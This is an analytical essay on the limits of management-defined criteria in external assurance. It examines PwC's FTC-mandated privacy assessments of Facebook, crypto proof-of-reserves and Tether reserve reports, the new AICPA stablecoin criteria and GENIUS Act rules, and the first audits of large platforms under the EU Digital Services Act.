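Facebook based part of its criteria on the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a framework from the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart. One principle allows an organisation to disclose personal information to third parties only for the purposes it has announced, and with the person's implicit or explicit consent. Facebook's criterion G is almost identical, but replaces "third parties" with "third-party developers", the outside companies that build apps on Facebook's platform.

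That narrower wording left out some companies that received user data. Facebook had given Apple, Amazon, Samsung and other device makers special access to profile information, including data about users' friends. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook defended this access by classifying the device makers as service providers, which the FTC's definition of a third party excludes. On that reading, criterion G did not apply to them. MLex found that PwC had noted weak monitoring of device makers in its 2013 report.

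Management also chose the controls for meeting the criteria, and Facebook (2015) told FTC staff in a letter that there were 61 of them by 2015. PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* again used company-specific criteria in both 2015 and 2017.

### What PwC tested

Facebook described the first assessment as 15 weeks of work at its headquarters by a team of 13, with more than 65 meetings. PwC listed its procedures as inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination. The FTC blacked out the tables of controls, tests and results, which fill 56 of the report's 79 pages, so outsiders can't tell how many items PwC sampled for any control, or whether it relied on interviews alone. Facebook acknowledged that PwC had identified areas where the design or operation of controls could improve.

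PwC disclosed some limits of its work. It gave no opinion on whether Facebook complied with privacy laws or with the industry codes Facebook had joined. It addressed the report to Facebook's management and restricted its use to management and the FTC. In its 2015 letter, PwC also said it had left out companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls.

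FTC staff read the reports and wrote to Facebook in June 2015 and June 2017 to ask how far PwC's work had covered newly acquired companies. PwC addressed both answers to Facebook, its client, although in 2015 it offered to speak to the FTC directly. The released versions of these exchanges include no questions about app developers.

The opinion for February 2015 to February 2017 has the same structure as the first. PwC (2017) examined management's assertion and agreed with it. The firm limited its conclusion with the phrases "in all material respects" and "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", which most later readers overlooked.

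### Where the Cambridge Analytica transfer fell

An app collected the data in 2014, and Facebook learned in late 2015 that the data had reached Cambridge Analytica, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The collection therefore falls in the period covered by PwC's 2015 report, and Facebook's discovery and response fall in the period covered by the 2017 report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the campaign group that obtained the 2017 assessment, estimated that 87 million people were affected (EPIC, 2018).

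Much of what is known about Facebook's handling of developers comes from the complaint that the US Department of Justice (2019) filed on the FTC's behalf. Facebook settled, so the allegations never went to trial. They fall into three groups when compared with the nine criteria.

Until April 2015, an app could collect profile data about a user's friends who had never installed it. Facebook switched this sharing on by default, and very few people found the setting that turned it off. None of the criteria prohibited the sharing. Criterion G accepted implicit consent, which Facebook could infer from an unchanged setting. The FTC's rule requiring express consent also exempted sharing started by another user authorised to see the data, if it didn't materially exceed the privacy settings of the person the data was about.

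The onward transfer to Cambridge Analytica was beyond the controls for a different reason. Facebook's policies banned developers from passing data to data brokers or advertising networks, but once an app had copied the data, Facebook relied on the developer's promise and on detecting any breach afterwards.

PwC's first report includes monitoring for material misuse of the platform among Facebook's controls, but there is no sign that anyone tested the substance of that monitoring. The report gives two examples: user complaints and a check for apps that lacked an active link to a privacy policy. The Department of Justice alleges that the automated tool checked only whether the link worked, and that Facebook did not review the policy itself. An assessor could test this control on a thousand apps, find that it ran every time and learn nothing about what the apps did with the data.

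Facebook's criteria also covered its response to the 2015 discovery, because criterion I required the company to adjust the programme when it learned of relevant circumstances. The test tables are blacked out, so it's impossible to tell whether PwC looked at how Facebook handled any particular case of misuse.

According to the complaint, Facebook considered how much money developers brought in when punishing them for breaking its rules, and did not tell its assessor, PwC. It is not known whether PwC heard about Cambridge Analytica. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) could not establish this from PwC's report, and PwC declined to comment.

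PwC's opinion may still have been correct by its own criteria. The controls may have run as Facebook described them, and a single developer's breach would not make them ineffective. One allegation is harder to reconcile with criterion G. After announcing that it had ended access to friends' data, Facebook allegedly kept that access open in private for more than two dozen developers, some of them for years. If that is true, Facebook was disclosing data for purposes it had not announced during the period PwC's opinion covered. PwC could easily have missed this, since a random sample drawn from millions of apps would almost never include one from those developers.

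In September 2013, Facebook reviewed a set of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 for each monthly user. A month later, senior managers observed that developers were widely misusing their permissions to access friends' data. Criterion B required Facebook to identify such risks and assess whether its safeguards were sufficient. By August 2013, Facebook had decided to end developers' access to friends' data, but it let existing apps keep that access for another 20 months, until April 2015. An assessor could still count the decision as evidence that the risk process worked.

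### "An assessment is not an audit"

PwC's report became public in April 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. PwC had concluded that a list of controls, chosen by Facebook, worked well enough by Facebook's criteria. AP reported in its headline that the audit had cleared Facebook. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* (2018) and The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018), which carried a Reuters story, interpreted the report the same way. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an assessor's report establishes and what the public thinks it establishes.

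The FTC shares the blame for the gap with readers. It had announced that Facebook must obtain "biennial privacy audits" (FTC, 2012), and it repeated the phrase in letters to members of the public who had commented on the settlement (FTC, 2012). David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". The FTC also prescribed the certificate's reference to protecting "the privacy of covered information". An assessor can normally ask management to narrow an overbroad claim, but PwC had to certify a broad claim that a regulator had written in advance.

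Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, published the most detailed criticism that same month in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018). She argued that the assessments were "woefully inadequate" because they relied on management's assertions. Facebook claimed to have a reasonable programme, and the assessor certified it on the basis of that claim. She quoted a security expert who compared the arrangement to a high jumper who builds the bar, records its height and clears it, while the certifier confirms only that the jump took place. In another expert's example, an assessor checks that the company has a strong password policy, whereas an auditor tries to open an account with a weak password.

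Some of this criticism overstates the problem. PwC stated that it had examined evidence for the assertion, as the AICPA's standards require. Gray herself wrote that a detailed enough attestation "will look very much like an audit". She also claimed that Facebook's checklist bore no resemblance to the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, but several of the nine criteria copy them almost verbatim. The nine one-sentence criteria do lack the framework's more detailed guidance, which she rightly valued.

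Her list of missing subjects is more convincing. In the redacted reports, she found no sign that the assessors had mapped where users' data went, asked whether users understood what they were agreeing to, or checked promises that executives made outside the official privacy policy. The reports also appeared to ignore known violations. The public version of Google's first assessment, under a similar order, doesn't mention an FTC case about the company's conduct on Apple's Safari browser, although the assessment covered the period of the case. Gray's proposed remedies included a standard FTC protocol, assessors who report directly to the FTC, and a clear statement that a completed assessment is no defence against enforcement. The last remedy addressed an ongoing dispute, in which Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen had objected in 2015 to the FTC faulting a company's data security after an outside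 assessor had approved it.

*Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes an audit, which measures compliance with predefined criteria, from an assessment, which certifies compliance with a standard that the company set. Gizmodo reported that Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, proposed that FTC staff who confused the two should stay after work and write out "An assessment is not an audit" 100 times. The accounting standards do not make this distinction. Renaming the reports would have corrected some readers' expectations but would not have changed what PwC tested.

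In 2012 the FTC told a commenter that the assessments would be an effective way to monitor compliance. In 2013 Facebook called PwC's work an "exhaustive examination". After the story broke, Facebook, PwC and the FTC said little publicly. Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told AP that the company remained committed to protecting people's information.

The documents support a better defence of PwC than any of these statements. The firm disclosed that the criteria were company-specific. The FTC, one of only two intended readers, could reject the assessor and demand the working materials behind each report, as well as any documents that called Facebook's compliance into question. Its staff could have asked what criterion G required in practice. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, blamed limited resources, telling a reporter that the country had been trying to do privacy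 oversight "on the cheap" (Daily Herald).

PwC's next report suggests that the format did not prevent a critical conclusion. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete its work for February 2017 to February 2019, but wrote that it would have found the controls not sufficiently effective. PwC faulted how Facebook authorised developers, trained employees and vetted new products. It also found that the control for handling privacy incidents was badly designed and did not cover all misuse by third parties. Facebook's practices had probably not become much worse since 2017, because the complaint traces the weak screening of developers back to 2012. PwC was now working during an FTC investigation and after congressional hearings, so it probably knew more and looked harder.

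### What changed in 2019

According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the July 2019 complaint accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order by misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what it made available to third parties, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The third charge contradicts the certificates that the FTC had been receiving.

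Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, a little under a month of its revenue at the time, and to accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak. The FTC (2019) said the new rules for the assessor would strengthen outside oversight.

| | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the assessor | An FTC official can refuse Facebook's choice | The FTC approves the assessor and can also remove it |
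| Evidence | Procedures "generally accepted in the profession" | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, without relying primarily on management's assertions |
| Result | A certificate of sufficient effectiveness | An evaluation of effectiveness that identifies gaps |
| App developers | Controls chosen by Facebook | Minimum controls set by the FTC |
| Accountability | Designated employees | A privacy committee of the board, and regular certifications by the chief executive, with personal penalties for false ones |

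The FTC also barred Facebook from misleading its assessor, a direct response to what the company had allegedly kept from PwC.

The minimum controls on developers probably matter more than the limit on management's assertions, because they replace some of Facebook's criteria with the regulator's. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, each developer with access to user data for its own app must certify every year what it uses each type of data for. Facebook must cut off developers who don't certify, and must test compliance at least once every 12 months. It may base penalties only on the severity of the violation, the developer's conduct and history, and the law. If Facebook excused a violation because the developer bought advertising, an assessor could now record that as a failure to meet a written standard.

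### The assessments since 2020

In June 2021, a new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported on the first six months. Protiviti (2021) stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. Its report was 230 pages long, compared with 54 for PwC's 2017 report. Protiviti found the programme "logical and appropriately comprehensive" and found meaningful progress. It also concluded that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

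In its cover letter to the FTC, Facebook called the order a "watershed moment" and highlighted Protiviti's remark that the key foundations of an effective programme were in place. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, published a summary that included areas to improve (*Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, 2021). Outsiders could not check either account against the full findings because parts of the assessment were blacked out. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, said that the FTC had decided what to redact, with input from the company and the assessor (MLex, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*).

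The new rules therefore produced the more critical report the FTC had asked for. It is harder to know whether they improved privacy, because Facebook had rebuilt its programme under heavy legal pressure and no earlier assessment used the same criteria as Protiviti's first report.

One failure from the period between the two assessors' reports shows how difficult the testing is. In 2018 Facebook promised that an app would lose access to a person's data if that person had not used it for 90 days. Because of a coding error, an app could still obtain an inactive user's non-public data by sending the request through the account of another person who used the app. A Facebook engineer noticed this in June 2020, and the company reported it to the FTC that month. An assessor who read the policy and checked that the 90-day timer ran would have found nothing wrong. Finding the error required tracing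 the routes by which data could leave, which is close to the data mapping that Gray had asked for two years earlier.

The FTC was not satisfied with the result. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* set out a further modification and called on the company to show why the FTC should not impose it. The FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a November 2024 decision on the agency's legal authority to make such changes.

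## Crypto reserve reports: from company-chosen checks to published criteria

Facebook's regulator eventually wrote some of the criteria for the company's assessments. Outsiders also began writing criteria for the crypto industry, where companies had chosen the checks behind their early reserve reports.

Many people who trade digital currencies such as bitcoin on crypto exchanges leave their coins with the exchange. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other exchanges wanted evidence that their own coins were still there. Several exchanges responded with "proof of reserves" reports, in which an outside firm compares the coins an exchange holds with the coins it owes.

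### Ten checks agreed with Binance

Binance, the largest exchange, hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars. Mazars' *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report* (2022), dated December 7, covers customers' bitcoin as of the last second of November 22, 2022. It also counts "wrapped" bitcoin, tokens on other blockchains that stand for bitcoin.

Mazars performed an agreed-upon procedures engagement, so it gave no opinion. It agreed on the ten checks with Binance, whose management acknowledged that the checks suited the purpose. Mazars made "no representation regarding the appropriateness" of the checks and noted that no independence requirements applied to the work. Yet it said the report's sole purpose was to give customers "additional transparency and reassurance".

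The checks covered four things before the final comparison:

1. **The coins.** Binance supplied its own balance reports and a list of the blockchain addresses where it kept the coins. A blockchain is a public ledger, so Mazars could look up each balance for itself. It found no difference above 1% between the ledgers and Binance's totals.
2. **Control of the addresses.** For some addresses, Mazars told management to move a set amount at a set time, then looked for the transaction. Only someone with the address's private key could have made it. For other addresses, Mazars checked only that public websites had labelled them as Binance's. It noted that those sites add labels on request, after a review, and that the process makes no reference to who holds the keys.
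3. **Customer balances.** Mazars read the scripts that extract balances from Binance's database, relying on management's explanation of the settings. It watched management run them, checked the totals and found no duplicate customers.
4. **A check for customers.** Mazars condensed all the customer records into a single code, using a structure called a Merkle tree. Customers could use it to confirm that the total included their own balance. If Binance had left someone out, the gap would come to light only if that person checked.

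The 1% tolerance was wide for this purpose, because it came to about 5,800 bitcoin and the surplus Mazars later calculated was only about 6,700.

### How 97% became 101%

Mazars reported two coverage ratios. The coins at Binance's addresses were the same in both, and only the amount owed to customers changed.

| Amount owed to customers | Bitcoin owed | Bitcoin held | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
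| All customer balances | 597,602 | 582,486 | 97% |
| After subtracting bitcoin lent to customers | 575,742 | 582,486 | 101% |

Binance lent bitcoin to some customers, who pledged other cryptocurrencies as security. Binance's management said the lent coins came only from customers whose savings products allowed lending. Binance still owed those savers their bitcoin, while the borrowers owed the same coins to Binance. Subtracting the loans from Binance's obligations lowered the total by about 21,900 bitcoin.

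Both ratios are arithmetically correct, but the 101% figure assumes that the borrowers repay or that their collateral holds its value against bitcoin. If every customer had withdrawn their bitcoin that night, Binance would have been about 15,100 coins short at the tested addresses and would have had to call in loans, sell the borrowers' collateral or find coins elsewhere.

The terms of the engagement defined "collateralized" as holding at least the net amount owed, after loans, so Binance met the definition. With the same coins, it would have failed a definition based on the gross amount. The tenth check dealt with the borrowers' security, but Mazars published no figures for it and recorded only that it had obtained management's list of values "to ensure" that the security was worth more than the loans.

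The only liabilities Mazars examined were bitcoin owed to customers. The report did not cover customers' holdings of other cryptocurrencies, such as ether. It also left out Binance's debts to lenders and suppliers, so it couldn't show whether the company was solvent. Mazars did not test internal controls, such as the rules on who could move customers' coins, or look at what happened after November 22.

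### Why Mazars stopped

Nine days after the report's date, Binance said that Mazars was pausing work for all its crypto clients, including the exchanges Crypto.com and KuCoin. Mazars told CoinDesk (2022) that it had paused only its proof-of-reserves work, and that such reports "do not constitute either an assurance or an audit opinion". It cited "concerns regarding the way these reports are understood by the public", according to Euronews (2022), and deleted a webpage containing a report. Inside Public Accounting's *Mazars Halts Crypto Work* (2022) adds two reasons reported by Bloomberg, that the reports had not reassured markets and that the firm was worried about media scrutiny. Customers had withdrawn $6 billion from Binance in three days that week.

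The public misunderstood the reports. Two months later, Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) still called Mazars' work an audit and described the reserves as larger than the debt, the result behind the 101% ratio. Mazars confirmed that the listed addresses held roughly the coins Binance claimed, so an accounting professor quoted by Fortune was too harsh in calling the report "worthless". But the report could not show whether Binance could pay everyone, which was mainly what customers wanted to know.

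On March 8, 2023, PCAOB staff warned American investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) that these reports are not audits and do not provide "any meaningful assurance". The document was a staff advisory, not a Board rule. An exchange could borrow coins for the day of the count, or lend them out the day after, and readers of the report would not know. The reports also provide no assurance about internal controls or governance.

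The staff added that management, not the accountant, determines the procedures in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. They were almost as skeptical of reserve reports that offer limited or reasonable assurance, because no uniform standards govern these reports and the results depend on which standards management and the accountant select.

### Tether: an opinion on management's accounting

Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount, usually one dollar, and holds reserves to back the promise. In 2021 Tether paid $41 million to settle US allegations that it had misrepresented its reserves, according to Accounting Today's *Stablecoin issuer Tether uses Deloitte for USAT reserve report*.

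Tether's quarterly reports go further than Binance's. BDO Italia, the Italian member of the BDO accounting network, gave a reasonable-assurance opinion under ISAE 3000 in its *Independent Auditors' Report on the Consolidated Reserves Report* (2023). It obtained confirmation letters directly from banks, arranged checks on gold, sampled the collateral behind loans and compared Tether's records with the blockchains. It agreed with management that on March 31, 2023, Tether had assets of at least $81.8 billion and liabilities of $79.4 billion.

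BDO's opinion was that the figures followed "the criteria, including Management's Key Accounting Policies". Most of the valuation rules in those policies come from international accounting standards, but management chose which ones to apply. Tether had just switched from valuing its bitcoin at the lower of cost or market value to valuing it at current market value. Tether reported that the switch did not change that day's valuation, but from then on, a rise in bitcoin's price above what Tether had paid would add to its reported reserves.

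The policies also left some difficult judgments to management. The valuations assumed normal trading conditions, which would not exist if token holders rushed to redeem. Management expected no credit losses on $5.3 billion of secured loans and valued them accordingly, but a loss of less than half their value would have wiped out the $2.4 billion surplus. BDO gave no assurance on management's assessment that Tether could stay in business or on the notes to the report, one of which states that reserves back all Tether tokens.

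BDO did not judge whether the reserves were safe enough. An assessor can test compliance with an investment limit only if one exists, and S&P Global, the credit rating agency, noted in 2024 that Tether had not disclosed which types of asset were eligible as reserves or what it would do if one fell sharply in value.

By 2026 the surplus had become larger but less steady. Tether (2026) announced a record surplus of $8.23 billion for the first quarter and said that BDO's work "confirms the accuracy" of its figures. Three months later the surplus had halved to $4.11 billion. By September 30 it had recovered to $7.95 billion, with reserves of $191.5 billion against liabilities of $183.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tether's Safety Cushion Nearly Doubles To $8B In A Single Quarter*. Tether held about 99,000 bitcoin at the end of June, and the rise in bitcoin's price probably accounts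 for about $2.5 billion of the $3.8 billion recovery. The reports covered only the quarter-end dates, so holders had no assurance about the weeks in between.

### A full audit that nobody can read

Tether had long said that the big accounting firms would not take it on, but Crypto Valley Journal's *Tether hires Big Four firm for first full audit of USDT reserves* reported that one had done so. On August 13, 2026, KPMG's US firm confirmed a clean opinion on the 2025 accounts of Tether International, the El Salvador company that issues USDT, according to Investing.com's *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026).

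An audit of annual accounts covers a year's income and cash flows as well as the balance sheet, and KPMG's opinion refers to US accounting rules that Tether did not write. This removes much of the problem of management setting its own criteria. But The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* reported that Tether published neither the accounts nor the opinion letter.

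Without the financial statements, outsiders cannot reconcile the reported figures for Tether's surplus. finews' *KPMG Counted Every Gold Bar* (2026) reports Tether's statement that the audited accounts showed a surplus of $6.8 billion at the end of 2025, whereas Crypto Valley Journal had put it at $6.3 billion in BDO's report for the same quarter. Different accounting rules could explain the gap. In Protos' *What the Tether audit means for the crypto industry*, the accounting academic Tyler Menzer called the audit "uninformative without the financial statements" and said that 99.93% of reported audits since 2000 had ended in a clean opinion.

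### Published criteria arrive

While Tether was using its own policies, an AICPA committee was writing common criteria for stablecoins. It published a draft in December 2023, which Deloitte's *AICPA Requests Comments on Proposed Framework Related to Asset-Backed Tokens* (2023) summarises. The draft covered the tokens that holders can redeem, the assets available to redeem them, and a comparison of the two at one point in time.

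After public comment, the committee released the final version on March 6, 2025. In its announcement, AICPA (2025) called it the first framework available for stablecoin issuers. Ami Beers of the AICPA told CFO Dive that the 27-page document took roughly three years to produce and that its use is voluntary. She compared an issuer to a casino, whose customers want to know that it holds enough money to buy back their chips.

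These criteria came from the committee that maintains the trust services criteria for SOC 2 reports, so assessors can treat them as established. They still leave important choices to the issuer. The 2023 draft measured whether assets were sufficient "in accordance with the token issuer's terms", so an issuer with lax terms could meet the benchmark if it disclosed them properly.

A reserve count also doesn't cover the days between counts. The committee therefore published a second draft, on controls, in June 2025 and asked for comments by August 11, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA proposes controls framework for stablecoin issuers*. AICPA's summary of the draft lists eight areas, including token creation, private key management and the handling of reserve assets. The accounting firm RSM supported the proposal in its comment letter.

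The final version followed on January 12, 2026. AICPA (2026) described it as a set of control objectives for judging whether controls are well designed and work over a specified period. This makes stablecoin reports similar to SOC 1 Type 2 reports, except that an outside committee wrote the control objectives. The issuer still designs the controls to meet them.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins, in July 2025. It requires licensed issuers to publish the composition of their reserves every month and to have a registered accounting firm examine the previous month's report. Tokenization Policy, a website on digital-asset rules, classes the accounting firm's work as an examination under the AICPA's section 205. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify the report each month. Issuers with more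 than $50 billion of stablecoins need an annual audit as well. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

Congress also decided which assets count as reserves, which Tether's assessor had to leave to management. Reserves may include cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills with no more than 93 days to maturity and a few similar holdings. They must be worth at least as much as the tokens in circulation.

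At the end of September 2026, Tether counted $191.5 billion of assets in USDT's reserves, or 104% of its liabilities. About $46 billion of that was gold, bitcoin, secured loans and shares, none of which the Act would accept. Without them, coverage falls to at most 79%. An accurate report on the same assets could therefore show either a surplus or a shortfall, depending on whether it applied Tether's policies or the Act's.

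Tether is based in El Salvador and does not fall directly under the Act, according to Crypto Valley Journal. It launched a separate coin for the US market, USAT, which Anchorage Digital Bank issues. In March 2026, Deloitte examined Anchorage's first reserve report, which showed $17.6 million in reserves for 17.5 million tokens (Bloomberg, *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Uses Deloitte for USAT Reserve Report*, 2026). Tether's USDT had about 10,000 times as many tokens in circulation.

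The monthly examination covers the reserve report but not the controls behind it. An issuer can have those controls examined against the AICPA's control objectives, but the Act itself does not require it.

### Why stablecoins got criteria so quickly

The AICPA took about three years to produce criteria for counting reserves and almost four to add criteria for controls. The first mandatory examinations may begin about five years after the work started. That is faster than in Facebook's case, where the FTC took seven years to set minimum controls, though stablecoins had several advantages.

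A stablecoin issuer's assets and liabilities can be counted. Anyone can add up the tokens on a public ledger, and a bank can confirm a deposit in writing. The issuer's promise to pay one dollar per token also implies a threshold of at least one dollar of reserves per token. People disagreed about which assets were safe enough, but the assets could already be measured in dollars.

Regulators supplied much of the rest. Jeff Trent, a PwC partner who chaired the group behind the controls criteria, wrote in *Building trust in stablecoins with the new AICPA controls criteria* that its members kept in close contact with regulators and considered existing guidelines, especially New York's. PwC stands to gain from the examinations he recommends, but his account fits the order of events. The group could draw on rules that New York had already written, and Congress then created a captive market for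 the reports.

Exchanges have fewer of these advantages. They hold many kinds of coin, lend some of them out and owe money to different groups on different terms, so even a precise count can produce a reserve ratio of 97% or 101%, depending on which assets and debts are included. The AICPA's criteria cover only tokens pegged to ordinary currencies, not the bitcoin that customers leave with Binance.

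## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The auditors of Europe's largest online platforms must decide, with reasonable assurance, whether companies such as Meta and TikTok take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the harm their services may do to society. This is harder than examining a stablecoin, where an accountant compares dollars with tokens.

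The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and threats to public health, civic debate and fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Under Article 37, they must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check their compliance with these and dozens of narrower duties. They must also publish the auditor's report. The European Commission enforces the rules for the largest services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

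### What auditors may see and conclude

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) sets the detailed rules. A platform must give its auditor all the data the auditor needs, including personal data, and access to its premises, staff, algorithms and test environments. The auditor must justify its sample sizes in the report, which SOC 2 assessors generally don't have to do.

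The platform chooses the auditor and checks that the firm is independent. The firm should not have advised the platform on the controls under audit, but the platform's financial auditor is eligible. Under the rules, the Commission cannot veto the choice in advance, whereas Facebook has needed the FTC's approval for its assessor since their 2019 settlement.

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

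- positive, if the platform complied;
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks;
- negative, if it did not comply.

A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall audit opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance on a duty may leave it without a conclusion but must explain why.

### Benchmarks that the platform supplies

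Before testing starts, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. The Commission set this rule even though it wanted auditors to design their methods without any influence from the platform.

Facebook, for example, has to handle users' complaints about its decisions in a timely manner, and it defines "timely" as within 72 hours. In its notes to the regulation, the Commission recommends a "positive with comments" opinion when a platform complies with its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks about them. On that reading, an auditor who found that Facebook met its limit but thought 72 hours was too long would still give a positive opinion, with a comment about the limit.

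Researchers have challenged this reading. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that a platform may supply metrics but may not decide what the law means, because Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the platform's interpretation of it. The Commission's instructions for the risk duties support his argument. For Article 35, the auditor has to assess the adequacy of the platform's measures by analysing whether they are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which includes comparing how the platform addressed each risk before and after it introduced them.

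### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms did 17 of the audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat and others, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of the results, and it includes some of the firm's own audits. In 2024, 84% of the overall opinions were negative, as were 19 of 23 in 2025. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion that year, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

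The overall label reveals little, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same label as one that fails 20. Counted duty by duty, only 6% of the conclusions in 2025 were negative. The results for single duties are more informative:

| Duty, 2025 reports | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content, and how to appeal (Art. 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
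| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security (Art. 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Art. 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate those risks (Art. 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors found the most failures in the duties that were easiest to check. For example, a sample of content reports shows whether the platform replied and mentioned the option to appeal. On the risk duties, the most common result was "positive with comments", which KPMG linked to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of those duties. Platforms seem unlikely to be much better at reducing harm to society than at sending notifications, so the difference in results may partly reflect how easily each duty can be checked.

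KPMG also found steady improvement, with negative conclusions falling from 11% to 6% of the total. Its totals exclude duties on which auditors withheld a conclusion, so the negative share falls when a platform's new auditor withholds a conclusion where the previous auditor gave a negative one, as happened with X in 2025.

| Audit | Auditor | Negative conclusions under Articles 34 and 35 | Conclusions withheld on all duties |
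|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2024 | EY | 0 | 14 |
| TikTok, 2024 | KPMG | 0 | 6 |
| X, 2024 | FTI | 2 | At least 1 |
| X, 2025 | BDO | 0 | 10 |

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the third-round documents published by December 1, 2026, when some were still missing. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

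### Risk assessment at YouTube and X

In the 2024 audit round, EY and FTI used very different tests for the duty to assess systemic risk. Much of that duty concerns recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees.

| | EY on YouTube | FTI on X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each score | Saw no evidence of "robust and effective" assessments |
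| Recommender systems | Checked that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description | Found gaps in X's analysis of how they influence risk |
| Result | Positive, in some cases perhaps with comments | Negative on Article 34(2) |

EY checked the recommender system and established that YouTube had described its software accurately. The result would have been the same whether or not the software steered teenagers towards harmful videos. Holznagel infers from the wording of EY's report that the firm did not form its own view of YouTube's risks.

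FTI judged what a risk assessment should contain. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, more borderline posts stay online but fewer people see them. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI faulted X for not asking whether leaving the posts up also created risk. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but could not produce the document.

The comparison may make FTI's audit look better than it was because, as Holznagel acknowledges, X may simply have complied less than other platforms. Most of FTI's findings also concerned analysis that X had failed to do, rather than harm that FTI had measured. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory. He concluded that auditors mostly limited themselves to procedural checks, and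 warned that even FTI's approach could put documentation ahead of substance.

His example is the rule that a platform must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. In the audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, three different firms recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. In these recommendations, none of the firms named a feature that the platform should have assessed. To do so, a firm would have had to decide what counts as critical.

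### Who decides what "frequently" means

The DSA contains many ambiguous terms, such as "promptly", "frequently" and "user-friendly". EY usually copied the legal text into its report as the audit criterion and added "management's definition" where the platform had one. Its contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY interpreted the law or called Meta's reading insufficient. The 2024 report on YouTube, published by Google (2024), lists management's own verdict on each duty, including risk mitigation.

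Platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block in the affected region. An auditor who applies that definition will therefore find nothing wrong if Facebook doesn't suspend someone who posts such content six times in a year.

*X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO's report on X's second audit, states that no occurrences were reported for 14 duties between August 2024 and June 2025. BDO therefore checked only the design of X's procedures for those duties, which include suspending frequent offenders. Whether a case requiring suspension occurs depends on what "frequently" means, and the report makes X responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks".

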